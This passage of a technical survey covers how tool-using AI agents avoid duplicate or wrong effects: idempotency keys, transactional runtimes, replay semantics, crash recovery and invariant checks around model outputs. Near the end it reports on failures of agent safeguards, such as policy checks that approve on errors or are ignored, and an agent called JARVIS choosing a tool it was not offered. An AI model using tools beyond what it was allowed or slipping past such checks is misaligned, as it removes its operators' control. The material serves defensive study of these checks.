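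Wang tested several such mechanisms by changing only the interface and keeping the task, fault and model fixed. In one comparison, actions took effect before the reply was lost. One interface exposed the rules for effects, such as which retries were idempotent, while the ordinary one left the agent to guess. The duplicate rate was 56.9 percentage points lower with the richer interface across 72 matched pairs of runs (95% interval 37.5 to 76.4). The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

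The richer interface also enforced its rules, so the benefit didn't come from better documentation alone. If a definition listed retries as safe but the handler ignored keys, the agent would probably cause more duplicates. Every run in this comparison included a lost reply, so the 56.9 points apply only when that fault occurs.

Duplicate actions are one of several ways a series of tool calls can leave the world in the wrong state even when each call works correctly. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) catalogues eight such failures and the capability an interface needs to prevent each one. A workflow here is a multi-step task that ends by either committing or aborting, and compensation is an action meant to undo an earlier one, such as a refund.

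| Anomaly | What happens | Capability that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action takes effect twice | Recognising repeats of the same logical operation |
| Missing effect | A workflow commits although a required effect never happened | A definite outcome for each call, and a way to make several effects happen together |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent tries to undo an action without knowing whether it happened | A definite outcome before compensating |
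| Uncompensated residue | A workflow aborts but one of its effects remains | A way to prevent or neutralise leftover effects |
| Premature effect | An effect that may have to be withdrawn happens before the workflow ends | A preview or a temporary hold |
| Contaminated speculation | A committed action relied on an effect that is later withdrawn | Visible dependencies, and control over when to commit |
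| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same thing, and the order matters | Coordination of access to the shared resource |
| Phantom compensation | An outsider reacts to an effect, and the reaction outlasts its withdrawal | Control over who can see the effect |

The first three anomalies are the mistakes an agent can make after a timeout. If the agent gets no reply from `create_charge`, it may charge Ana again, ship her order without payment, or refund 50 dollars that she never paid. A refund tool that first checks whether the charge exists avoids the last mistake, but it also has to stop the original request from running later. Otherwise a delayed charge can go through just after the tool has found nothing to refund.

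The others can occur even when every reply arrives. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and the 1,600-euro total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A price quote or a temporary hold would have let the agent add up the costs before committing to either booking.

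### Four limits on black-box tools

A runtime that can only call a tool and wait for a reply can't rule out all of these anomalies, however well its developers build it. Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits:

1. **Unknown outcomes.** Without a status lookup, a safe retry or a lasting acknowledgement, the runtime can't both finish a workflow after an ambiguous call and guarantee a correct result. Retrying risks a duplicate, committing risks a missing effect, compensating risks an orphaned refund, and aborting risks a leftover charge. Waiting avoids these risks but leaves the workflow unfinished.
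2. **Irreversible conflicts.** If two agents make irreversible changes to the same thing and the order matters, nobody can generally repair the result afterwards. Something has to control the order in advance.
3. **Outside reactions.** If a supplier starts work because of an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the work. The only general protection is to keep the offer hidden until it is final.
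4. **Several irreversible effects.** The runtime can't make effects at two unrelated services happen together or not at all. If it crashes after the first, it may be unable either to finish or to go back. Avoiding this requires both services to support a protocol in which each prepares its effect and then waits for a common signal to commit.

Trofimov and Novikov present these limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs for later. They also only conjecture that their categories cover every relevant failure. Li proves an important part of the first limit, for policies that can only read and retry.

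### What tool definitions declare today

Trofimov and Novikov then checked how much of this a client can learn from the four MCP annotations. On July 27, they requested the tool list from every remote server in the official registry, without calling any of the tools. About half of the 9,234 servers returned at least one tool, and those servers listed 98,291 tools in total.

Most tools had annotations, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of all tools and set all four fields on every one.

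| Share of tools that | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Set at least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| Set all four | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Set none | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Are marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Have a destructive hint that means anything | 12.9% | 11.7% |

The combination in the fourth row is the most common in the full set, but two of its four fields add no information because they don't apply to read-only tools. The census covers only remote servers that responded, and programs that users run on their own machines may differ.

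The annotations can't fully express any of the eight capabilities, so using them better would not solve the problem. The closest is `idempotentHint`, which can indicate that repeating a call is safe, but not which argument carries a key or how long the service stores it. The `create_charge` schema has a key argument, but software reading the schema has no standard way to recognise what it is for. No annotation covers status lookups, compensation, holds, the order of conflicting changes or who can see an effect.

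MCP's Tasks extension gives the client a handle for checking on a long-running call. This helps when the call's outcome is unknown, but the reply containing the handle can also be lost. As Wang points out, the extension also doesn't determine whether a retry would repeat an effect.

Li proposes three additions to the protocol: a standard argument for idempotency keys, a declared way to check the status of every write, and published limits on read lag and time in flight. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system whose tool definitions already contain some of this information. Each definition lists the fields that make up the idempotency key and marks whether the tool reads data, writes data, or commits an effect that is irreversible or reaches beyond the caller's area. Tools that commit such effects must offer a preview.

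For `create_charge`, the missing information could fit in a few lines. The field names in this sketch are invented and are not part of MCP:

```json
{
  "idempotencyKey": { "argument": "idempotency_key", "keptFor": "30 days" },
  "statusTool": "get_charge_by_key",
  "longestTimeInFlight": "10 minutes",
  "readLag": "0 seconds",
  "compensationTool": "refund_charge"
}
```

The status tool has to distinguish a pending charge from one that will never happen, because "not found" could otherwise mean either. All these fields would be claims about the handler and, like the rest of the definition, could be false.

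### Transactional runtimes

A database can group several changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or leaves no trace. Transactional runtimes try to give an agent's actions a similar property by holding effects back until the whole task is ready. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built one that places an adapter in front of each tool. The adapter identifies the resources a call touches, supplies an idempotency key and assigns each effect to a class:

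- Reversible effects, such as refundable bookings, happen immediately. If the transaction aborts, Atomix tries to undo them.
- Bufferable effects, such as writes to local files, wait until the transaction commits.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails, also wait, and the agent receives a message that the call is queued.

An optional fourth class covers services that handle idempotency keys themselves. `create_charge` belongs there, provided the caller supplies a key.

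When the agent has finished a group of actions, the surrounding software seals the transaction, so that nobody can add more. Atomix must then make sure that no earlier work on the same resources is still coming. It numbers transactions in order and keeps a counter for each resource, called a frontier, which advances to a transaction's number only when all earlier transactions on that resource have finished. A transaction T with number e(T) commits only if

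frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change.

This prevents an agent from acting on a booking that another agent is about to cancel. But the frontier covers only work that the software around the agent can track. If a request times out but is still pending at an outside service, that software can't detect it any better than any other client could.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault on each call. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leftover or duplicated effects, while six other methods completed 0% to 7%. Replaying from saved checkpoints did about as well as Atomix, at 53%. In workflows that should have aborted, Atomix sent none of 500 emails, while checkpoint replay sent 200. But when the team deliberately assigned emails to the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500.

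*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to a whole task. The agent changes files in a private copy of the workspace, while messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. The runtime also tracks which results each action depends on. It checks everything together before committing, so it can detect when a harmless-looking message summarises a file that contains a password. In 45 risky workflows that the team constructed, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

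Every action in Cordon's outbox has an idempotency key and a status. After a crash, actions that were still waiting stay in the outbox. Cordon resends an action only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed to complete. Otherwise, it records what is known and leaves the case for review or compensation. This is close to the RetryBench rule, and it means a person may need to resolve a charge whose outcome is unknown.

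Both runtimes depend on information that MCP definitions don't provide:

- Every call that has an effect must go through the runtime. If an agent can reach the payment processor with a shell command, the protection doesn't apply.
- Somebody must describe each tool's effects correctly. Cordon rejects tools that can't describe their effects, or records them as violations, but neither runtime can detect every description that is wrong.
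- The tool must honour the key. Atomix prevents duplicate retries only within a single running process, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that an action happens exactly once if that process crashes.

Neither runtime can guarantee that several irreversible effects will either all happen or not happen at all. Suppose a transaction charges Ana through a service that offers no refunds and then emails her a receipt. Atomix releases the two effects one after the other. If the charge succeeds and the email keeps failing, Atomix stops, records which effect succeeded and reports the problem to the operator.

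## What it means to replay an agent's run

When a host crashes partway through a run, its replacement has to determine what the agent had already done and continue from there. Agent runtimes usually do this by replaying a record of the run. Developers use "replay" for both rebuilding the agent's state from the record and continuing the run from that state. Rebuilding the state is easy and always gives the same result if the record is complete, but continuing without charging a customer again is harder.

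### State as a fold over a log

In event sourcing, a program never changes its state directly. It appends events to an ordered log and computes its state from the log. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, an open-source agent runtime that works this way. In such a runtime, the log for Ana's invoice might look like this:

```text
1  user request      charge Ana for the May invoice
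2  model requested   messages and tool definitions
3  model replied     call create_charge: Ana, 5000, usd
4  tool requested    create_charge: Ana, 5000, usd
5  tool replied      charged 50.00 USD
```

The runtime starts from an empty state S₀ and applies a function, `evolve`, to each event in turn. Programmers call this a fold:

state(L) = evolve(… evolve(evolve(S₀, e₁), e₂) …, eₙ)

The model's reply is event 3. The `evolve` function reads the reply from the log and never calls the model. If `evolve` is pure (its output depends only on its inputs), folding the same log twice gives the same state. The proof is a one-line induction on the number of events. The proof holds however unpredictable the model is, because the log contains only the reply the model gave.

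For the same reason, the proof does not cover running the agent again. In a second run, the runtime sends the request in event 2 to a live model, which may look up the invoice first, choose a different amount or ask the user a question. Nakajima claims determinism only for logs that already exist.

ActiveGraph can also rerun the agent's own code against a log. When the code requests a model reply, the runtime hashes the whole request, including the messages, model name and tool definitions, and returns the reply recorded under that hash. For a tool call, it hashes the tool's name and arguments. The code must not read the clock, generate its own random numbers or contact the outside world except through the runtime. Nothing enforces these rules in advance, but a strict replay compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference.

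By default, the runtime makes a live call when it finds no recorded match, for example because a developer has edited a prompt. This is convenient for model calls but risky for payments. If the edited prompt leads the model to call `create_charge` with slightly different arguments, the call no longer matches the recorded one, and the runtime could charge Ana again.

In Nakajima's main demonstration, an agent researches three companies, producing 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs gave byte-identical logs, but every model and tool reply came from a recording. The demonstration therefore shows that the runtime can serve recorded replies correctly, but it doesn't show that a live agent would behave the same way twice.

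### Seven meanings of "replay"

Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, re-examined the claims about ActiveGraph and separated seven assertions that people make when they say that a run "replays". For each one, the payment agent offers an example that passes it and fails another:

| Assertion | What it requires | Example that passes | What the example fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte | The stored files are identical | Two copies of a log that lacks the model's replies | Execution |
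| Trace | The same events occur in the same order | Two logs with the same events but a different order of JSON fields | Byte |
| Projection | Folding the events gives the same relevant state | One run looks up the invoice once, and another looks it up twice | Path |
| Path | The model calls, tool calls and actions are the same | Two runs make the same calls, but a colleague adds a note to one log | Trace |
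| Decision | The runs reach the same conclusion | Both runs find that Ana owes 50 dollars, but only one checks her past payments | Path |
| Execution | The code can rerun with no live calls | The log is complete, but someone has since refunded the charge | Environment |
| Environment | The outside world matches the log | Ana's ledger shows the logged charge, but the log lacks the model's reply | Execution |

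The list is ordered roughly from assertions about the file to assertions about the outside world, but one assertion doesn't always imply the next. An auditor who wants to know what the agent believed at noon needs only projection. A host recovering from a crash needs execution for the finished part of the run, and it must also check whether the ledger matches the log before it sends anything new.

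### When the schedule changes the outcome

Replaying a fixed log also hides whether the events could have happened in a different order. ActiveGraph agents are made of behaviours, pieces of code that react to events by emitting new ones, and a scheduler decides what runs first. If no two behaviours write to the same part of the state, it may seem that the order can't matter. Nakajima found a counterexample with three behaviours, which translates to payments as follows:

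- The first loads the invoice and emits `invoice-ready`.
- The second loads Ana's payments and emits `payments-ready`.
- The third reacts to `invoice-ready`. It checks whether `payments-ready` has already arrived and writes the answer to `payments_seen`.

Only the third behaviour writes a fact, so no writes can overlap. The outcome still depends on the schedule:

| | Invoice event first | Payments event first |
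|---|---|---|
| Has `payments-ready` arrived when the third behaviour is triggered? | No | Yes |
| Final value of `payments_seen` | 0 | 1 |

If a fourth behaviour charged the invoice whenever `payments_seen` was 0, Ana would pay under one schedule and not the other, yet both logs would replay perfectly. A check for conflicting writes misses the problem because the dependency comes from what the third behaviour reads and what triggers it.

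Nakajima also tested groups of up to eight behaviours that wrote to different places and didn't read each other's data or trigger each other. Each group ended in the same state under all four schedules. A useful general rule would have to cover reads and triggers as well as writes, and Nakajima doesn't offer one.

ActiveGraph's real scheduler handles events in order of arrival and behaviours in the order developers registered them. This order is repeatable, so ordinary replay tests pass even if the agent depends on that order. The dependence might appear only when somebody runs the behaviours in parallel or moves to a different database.

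### Where a run can fork

A fork copies the first part of a log and continues from there as a new run. People use forks to ask what would have happened if the agent had done something differently. Copying events is cheap, but whether the new run may act on them depends on where the cut falls. Nakajima defines four properties that a cut can have:

- Projection replay means that the copied events give the same state as they did in the original.
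- Strict execution replay means that the code can rerun the copied part without any live calls.
- External continuation means that the new run may go on to act, provided that its environment matches the copied events and that it never repeats a recorded one-time effect.
- Counterfactual world means that the outside world also looks as it would if the discarded events had never happened. This is relative to a chosen set of observations, such as the entries in Ana's ledger.

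Applied to the five-event log above, three of the properties give these results:

| Cut | Projection replay | External continuation | Counterfactual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| After event 1 | Holds | Holds in an environment where Ana hasn't been charged | Fails, because the real charge remains |
| After event 4 | Holds | Fails, because the charge may or may not have happened | Fails |
| After event 5 | Holds | Holds if the runtime serves the recorded result | Holds on the same condition |

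Nakajima then assessed every possible cut in 5,540 public ActiveGraph logs from an archive of synthetic experiments. A log with n events has n + 1 cuts, so the logs have 317,296 cuts in total.

| Property | Holds | Holds on a condition | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection replay | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| External continuation | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
| Counterfactual world | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

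Projection scored perfectly, as the induction predicts for any well-formed log. Continuation failed at the 36,251 cuts that separate a model request from its reply. There is one such cut for each request, including 24 requests that never got a reply. This count reflects how often these agents called a model, so it isn't a failure rate. In the 120,969 conditional cases, the new run must use a recorded model reply instead of calling the model again. The 160,076 cuts with no condition all come before the first model call, so there is no call to repeat.

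Nakajima counts every model call as a one-time effect because it costs money, which makes the counterfactual row strict. Someone who cared about payments but not about model bills would reject fewer cuts.

The archive also contained 121 real forks. Their 16,625 copied events matched the originals in every field compared, but none of the copied parts contained an external request, so the archive gives no evidence about what happens when users fork a run after it has made one. Nakajima built and tested one such fork separately, using an offline stand-in for a model, and the fork reused the recorded reply without a second call.

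All of this evidence comes from one family of software, and Nakajima wrote the papers describing and assessing it. The checker also recognises external effects from a list of event types, so an effect with an unlisted type would make a cut look safer than it is.

### A theorem about replay

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, set out conditions under which rerunning a recorded execution must succeed. They describe an execution by three things:

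- C, a contract that fixes who authorised the run, what it may do and for how long
- T, a log of signed events, each containing a hash of the event before it
- R, a replay context with the software versions, tool schemas, random seeds and captured outside inputs

A validator checks that the log is well formed and unaltered, that every action had permission, that refused actions have no recorded effect, and that the captured inputs match their hashes. The theorem is then:

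Replay produces the same final result and the same changes to stored state as the original run if the validator accepts (C, T, R), the interpreter is deterministic, and every step declares all its dependencies.

The proof is again by induction. Both runs start from the same state. If they agree up to some event, the next step has the same declared inputs in both and no undeclared input can affect it, so a deterministic interpreter must produce the same next state.

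Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. If the `create_charge` handler reads an exchange rate from an undeclared file, the validator accepts the log, but the replay may still differ. Rhodes and Kang point out that a validator can't detect such an input from the log alone. A language model as companies normally run it also isn't a deterministic interpreter, so its replies have to be among the captured inputs unless engineers make inference deterministic.

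Trusting the validator's verdict requires further assumptions. Attackers must be unable to forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. One uncompromised authority must decide which actions to allow. The recorder must be honest, and its clock must never run backwards. The log must contain every effect.

Rhodes and Kang support the last assumption with a design rule. Only one component has the credentials to change anything, and it must get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each change. Every change therefore has a log entry, but the log may also contain entries for changes that never happened, because the component could crash after getting the acknowledgement and before making the change.

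The theorem gives execution replay in Nakajima's sense, not environment replay. As Rhodes and Kang stress, the rerun is consistent with the recorded inputs, but the real data sources and tools may have changed since then.

### Earlier work on safe restarts

Researchers studied safe restarts for ordinary programs long before language-model agents existed. *Building on Quicksand* (2009) describes a common pattern in fault-tolerant systems, in which engineers divide an algorithm into idempotent steps and save enough information between them for another machine to continue.

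Ramalingam and Vaswani (2013), in *Fault Tolerance via Idempotence*, turned this pattern into a general construction with a proof. They defined a small programming language in which a computation can fail at any moment and clients repeat their requests. A program in this language becomes safe to restart if it follows these rules:

1. Give each computation a unique identifier and number its steps.
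2. Before a step that has an effect, look for a saved result under that identifier and step number. If there is one, use it.
3. Otherwise, carry out the step and save its result in the same database transaction.

Ramalingam and Vaswani proved that such a program behaves as it would on a machine that never fails, except that it may send the same reply more than once. They distinguish this guarantee from a weaker one that covers only safety. A bank transfer that ignores repeated requests never moves the money twice, which satisfies the weaker guarantee. But if the transfer crashes after taking the money from one account, it will also ignore the retry that should have paid it into the other.

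Their treatment of random choices applies to agents too. The program saves each choice as if it were an effect, so a restart makes the same choice again. A model's reply is one such choice. If a runtime numbered the steps but didn't save the replies, a restarted model might send an email at step 4, where it had charged Ana before the restart. The runtime would then find the saved result for step 4 and return the receipt for the charge as the result of the email.

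Serverless computing raises the same issue, because a cloud platform runs short functions on demand and may run them again after a failure. In *Formal Foundations of Serverless Computing*, Jangda, Pinckney and colleagues (2019) give an example of a banking function that can make the same deposit twice. Their corrected version, which saves a transaction identifier along with the new balance, is more than twice as long. They also proved that if a function satisfies a safety condition, its programmer can reason with a simpler model that leaves out the platform's restarts and its reuse of running copies.

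Both solutions save the identifier and the effect in a single transaction. A host can't do that when an external payment processor makes the charge.

### Defining idempotent replayability

An exact definition of idempotence has to allow for partial and overlapping attempts. *Fast and Fair Randomized Wait-Free Locks* (2021) defines it for code that several processes may run at the same time. The code is idempotent if, in any history of such runs, the surplus steps could be deleted to leave a valid history containing a single run.

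A similar definition for agents can count effects. Let x be any execution of an agent's run, including crashes, restarts, replays and repeated requests, and let n(o, x) be the number of times that the logical operation o takes effect in it. The run has idempotent replayability if every such execution meets three conditions:

1. Safety: n(o, x) ≤ 1 for every logical operation o.
2. Consistency: if the agent continues after o, it uses the result that o produced when it took effect.
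3. Progress: if the crashes eventually stop and the tools eventually reply, every operation that the run has started gets a definite result.

Without the progress condition, a host that never restarted anything would qualify. The consistency condition matters even for idempotent tools because, as Nakajima notes, repeating a call may leave the world unchanged but return a different receipt number or timestamp, and the agent might then act differently.

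The definition of replay depends on what counts as one logical operation. Two separate purchases can have identical arguments. If the model regenerates a charge after a crash, the new call belongs to the original operation even if its arguments differ. The runtime therefore can't identify an operation by its arguments and has to assign each one its own identifier.

### A crash between the charge and the log entry

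Suppose the host sends the `create_charge` request, the processor charges Ana's card, and the host loses power before logging event 5. The replacement host rebuilds the run's state from the log and finds a request with no reply.

Logging the charge as complete before sending the request wouldn't remove the gap, because a crash between the two steps could leave a record of a charge that never happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes this gap as one that a runtime can't close, because the outside system and the runtime's log don't commit together.

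What the replacement host does next determines whether Ana pays twice. Assume that `create_charge` also accepts a short memo:

| Design | What happens after the restart | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| The host logs nothing until the reply arrives | The model forms the call again, with a new key | 2 |
| The host logs the request but makes a new key for each attempt | The processor sees an unknown key | 2 |
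| The host computes the key from the model's latest arguments | The memo changes from "May invoice" to "Invoice for May", and so does the key | 2 |
| The host computes the key from a logged operation identity | The processor recognises the key and returns the original reply | 1 |
| The same, but the processor has deleted the key | The processor treats the request as new | 2 |

The failures point to three requirements.

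First, the host must save the operation's identity and arguments before sending the request, and the saved entry must survive the crash. After a restart, the host has only the log. If it saved nothing before sending, the log would look the same whether Ana had been charged or the request had never been sent, and nothing would link a new request to the old one. Restoring an old backup of the log causes the same failure, because it removes the identities saved after the backup was made.

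Second, the host must compute the key from that identity, for instance as

k = hash(run identifier, operation number)

Every attempt then has the same key, whatever the model would write after the restart. The host should also resend the saved arguments, because a well-designed tool rejects a reused key if the arguments have changed. Xu's runtime computes the key from both the action's identifier and its arguments. It never repeated an effect in its crash tests, because Xu had recorded the model's replies beforehand and reused them, so the arguments never changed. With a live model, a reworded request would have produced a new key unless the runtime had saved the original arguments.

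Third, the tool must keep the key long enough. If the charge first takes effect at time t₁ and the last attempt arrives at t₂, then

time the tool keeps the key > t₂ − t₁

The right side includes any time the host is down. If the processor keeps keys for 24 hours, and the host crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday morning, a retry charges Ana again.

These requirements are enough if the tool handles keys correctly. All attempts at one operation have the same key, and the tool still has that key whenever a later attempt arrives. If the host keeps sending the request until it has logged a reply, all three conditions follow from Li's proof that keys are sufficient. Two separate purchases have different operation numbers, so neither blocks the other.

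A crash at any other point is easier to handle. If the host crashes before saving the identity, it has sent nothing, so the model can safely choose again. If it crashes after logging event 5, it uses the recorded result and sends nothing.

If the key may have expired, or the tool doesn't accept one, the host can look for the charge or stop and ask a person. Jarmak demonstrated the second option with a workflow that merges code changes, killing it after it requested a merge but before it saved the result. The plain version requested the merge again and reported success. The guarded version, which recorded the planned merge before requesting it, made only one request, marked the run as failed and alerted a person. Stopping this way avoids a duplicate request but leaves the run unfinished, which is usually the better choice for a payment.

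### When a restored model words its request differently

These requirements assume that the host resumes from its latest log entry. Many agent frameworks also let users go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's earlier state. If the checkpoint comes before the model's reply, the restored agent queries the model again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the restored model words its request slightly differently, for example with a new reference number, and the server accepts it as a new request. In the team's test with simulated services, all ten runs with a restore repeated a completed action, while none of the ten runs without one did. The test used a single model, but the team also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks. Single-use approvals can also reappear in the restored state, so the server needs its own record of which ones the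 agent has used.

The proposed remedy keeps a record of irreversible calls outside the state that the framework restores. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the record. If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, the agent receives the earlier result. Otherwise, the system blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch.

Zheng and colleagues haven't tested this remedy, and it relies on a language model's judgement. The model could mistake a repeated charge for a new one, or a second real purchase for a repeat. Assigning operation identities avoids that judgement during an ordinary crash recovery, but it can't determine whether a user who goes back to an earlier point wants to recover the same charge or make another.

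Suppose an agent pauses for approval, someone answers, and a second answer to the same pause arrives with a different value. The second answer should have no effect if it is a stray duplicate, but it should lead to a new outcome if the user is deliberately forking the run. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proves that no runtime can handle both cases correctly unless the request indicates whether it is a fork.

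Khan included both rules in a contract for resuming runs and proved that a reference model in TLA+ satisfies it. Existing frameworks did less well in tests that used no language model. LangGraph 1.2.9 kept completed work when a run paused for a person, but after the process was killed, it repeated work it had already saved. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps with outside effects, although its documentation says it doesn't.

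Duplicates also occurred when several processes resumed the same paused run at once. In 36 of the 40 configurations tested, every process carried out the approved action. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in a shared database before continuing, so that only one could proceed. For `create_charge`, a key based on the run identifier and operation number would add a second safeguard, because all the processes would send the same key.

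## What can be proved when one component is a language model

Operation identities prevent duplicate charges however the model words its requests. Engineers can prove many other safety properties without a specification of the model, too. The argument goes:

1. The model may return anything.
2. Fixed code checks each output before it takes effect.
3. Every step that this code accepts preserves the invariant.
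4. The invariant therefore holds throughout every run, whatever the model returns.

To write this as a formula, let I be the invariant, s₀ the starting state and ω = a₁, a₂, a₃, … any sequence of model outputs. The condition check(s, a) is true if the code lets output a take effect in state s, and step(s, a) is the state that results. An output that isn't a well-formed call always fails the check. The state after each output is

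sₙ = step(sₙ₋₁, aₙ) if check(sₙ₋₁, aₙ) is true, and sₙ₋₁ otherwise

The claim is then:

[ I(s₀) ∧ ∀s ∀a ( I(s) ∧ check(s, a) ⇒ I(step(s, a)) ) ] ⇒ ∀ω ∀n I(sₙ)

The proof is by induction on n. The invariant holds at the start by assumption. Suppose it holds after n − 1 outputs. If the check rejects the next output, the state stays the same, so the invariant still holds. If the check accepts it, the condition on accepted steps gives I(sₙ).

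The proof does not depend on where the outputs came from, so it holds whether the model is capable, is error-prone, follows an attacker's instructions, or is a replacement the vendor has just introduced.

### No charge above the approved amount

Suppose every charge belongs to a logical operation o. Before the agent can charge anything, the user approves a customer, a currency and a maximum amount, limit(o), and nobody can change the approval afterwards. The invariant is that every charge in the ledger has the approved customer and currency and an amount of at most limit(o).

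The check accepts a `create_charge` call for operation o only if an approval exists, the customer and currency match the approval, and amount ≤ limit(o). An accepted call adds that one charge to the ledger.

An empty ledger satisfies the invariant. After an accepted step, the old charges still satisfy it because neither they nor their approvals have changed, and the new charge satisfies it because the check compared the values that appear in the invariant. By the theorem, no run can contain a charge above the approved amount. If the user approves 5000 cents for Ana's May invoice and the model requests 500000, the check rejects the call.

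The proof works only if approvals cannot change. If the user could lower the limit from 5000 to 3000 after the charge, the ledger would violate the invariant even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

This invariant still allows two charges of 5000 for the same operation. To limit the total, the check must require paid(o) + amount ≤ limit(o), where paid(o) is the total already charged for o in the ledger. The same induction works, but the host has to check the amount and record the charge in one transaction, so that simultaneous calls can't both pass against the same old total.

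### Where the assumptions can fail

The proof applies only if every state change goes through the check, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. The condition fails if the model has a shell with access to the payment processor, or if it can write an approval in any way.

Real agents often fall short of this. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found several examples. The coding agent SWE-agent enforces a limit of one action per reply only when the reply is a function call. In the browser agent Skyvern, a policy engine denied a click in every test run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision.

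The checking code can also be wrong. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional policy check that has a model decide whether to allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. The surrounding code allows the call if the model's reply is empty or can't be parsed, or if the request fails. Five of the function's six exit paths allow the call. Two later safeguards would block the call on an error, but they never receive one because the function returns an approval instead.

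Finally, step(s, a) has to match what the tool does. This assumption fails if the handler confuses cents with dollars, and it can fail if a call reaches a different release of the handler. A spending limit that the payment processor itself enforces would cover some of these cases, as well as any route to the processor that the developers forgot.

### Contracts around model calls

Weng and colleagues also measured how often programs enforce the conditions they rely on. They located 496 places where the 40 systems call a model and act on the reply. For each one, an AI agent used a description of the call's purpose, without access to the code, to derive the contract that the call needs. A second agent extracted the contract that the code implements, and a third compared the two. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments to check the results, in full or by sample.

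They distinguish three levels of protection, which are easy to see for the charge limit:

- The prompt tells the model never to exceed the approved amount.
- Code compares the amount with the approval.
- The tool takes only an invoice number and looks up the amount itself, so the model can't choose one.

The programs enforced 78% of their constraints at one of the two stronger levels. But 67% of the constraints on the request itself, such as instructions and output formats, depended on the model to follow them. Code can't check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but it can check others, and 268 constraints on the form of the output appeared only in a prompt. For example, one trading agent's prompt specifies at most eight indicators with exact names, but the agent's code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

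Having a check was no guarantee that it was adequate:

| When the constraint applies | Existing constraints that code checks | Needed constraints not fully met |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 86% | 62% |
| In the request | 25% | 47% |
| After the reply | 97% | 72% |

Programs usually checked whether a reply had the right format, and less often whether the proposed action was acceptable. Code checked 82% of the call sites both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met their whole contract.

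The 5.3% figure overstates how dangerous these systems are, because a call site fails if it misses any one of its constraints, and only 114 of the 1,697 gaps (7%) were on a path by which a bad output could do damage. The researchers traced these 114 gaps to 60 faults and triggered 38 of them in tests, sometimes without an attacker. In all five runs, one agent, JARVIS, chose a tool it hadn't been offered.

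Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original exploit for all 38 faults, though variants or related paths remained for 15. This is good evidence for fixed checks. The 22 faults that never occurred were usually absent because the model or its provider's safety system refused to produce the harmful value, which a different model might produce.

### Why the proof can't promise a finished task

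No theorem about all model outputs can guarantee that Ana's invoice will be paid. The sequences covered by ∀ω include one in which the model returns an empty reply every time, so nobody is charged. In others, the model looks up the weather instead, or charges Ana one cent and stops. Proving completion would require an assumption about the model, such as that it eventually proposes an acceptable charge.

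Fixed code can guarantee some liveness properties by itself. If every model call ends or times out, a host can guarantee that it will alert the user after ten rejected calls. This does not guarantee that a requested payment will be made.

A permitted call can still be wrong. If Ana has already paid by bank transfer, a 50-dollar charge is within the limit but unwanted. The developer can add a balance check, and more checks as people think of other cases. But nobody has a formula for "this call serves the user", so no finite list of checks is sure to capture it.

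A system that blocks every call also keeps the invariant, but it completes no tasks. Dantas and colleagues therefore use the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule, which is zero for such a system.

### An architecture with one decision point

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, built a whole architecture around the argument. A human expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and rules in some field. A language model derives the agents' roles and the invariants from it and turns them into code. Each agent sees only the part of the state that its role needs, and it can only propose changes. A component called the meta-agent, which runs a fixed checklist, handles one proposal at a time:

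1. It computes the state that the proposal would produce.
2. It evaluates the invariants on that state, in order, and stops at the first failure.
3. It commits the new state if every invariant holds. Otherwise it rejects the proposal or refers it to a person.
4. It adds exactly one entry to a permanent log.

Because the meta-agent checks the resulting state rather than the request, it rejects a state that breaks an invariant even when the cause is a bug in the code that computes the state.

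Sterling's main theorem has the same form as the one above, with a broader ω. The sequence, which Sterling calls an oracle trace, includes model replies, tool replies, clock readings and the order in which agents act. The order matters when agents share a resource. Suppose two agents share a budget of 100,000 dollars, and one requests 45,000 and the other 60,000. The budget covers either purchase but not both. The meta-agent rejects whichever comes second, and the theorem covers both orders.

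One application is billing for drug tests under an Arizona health programme. A patient with more than 90 days of abstinence may have three detailed tests in 90 days. Suppose he has one on March 23, and a cheaper screening test on March 26 detects opioids. He now falls under a rule that allows one detailed test every seven days, so a second one on March 26 isn't covered. A billing agent with only the old abstinence record would approve it, but the meta-agent has both records.

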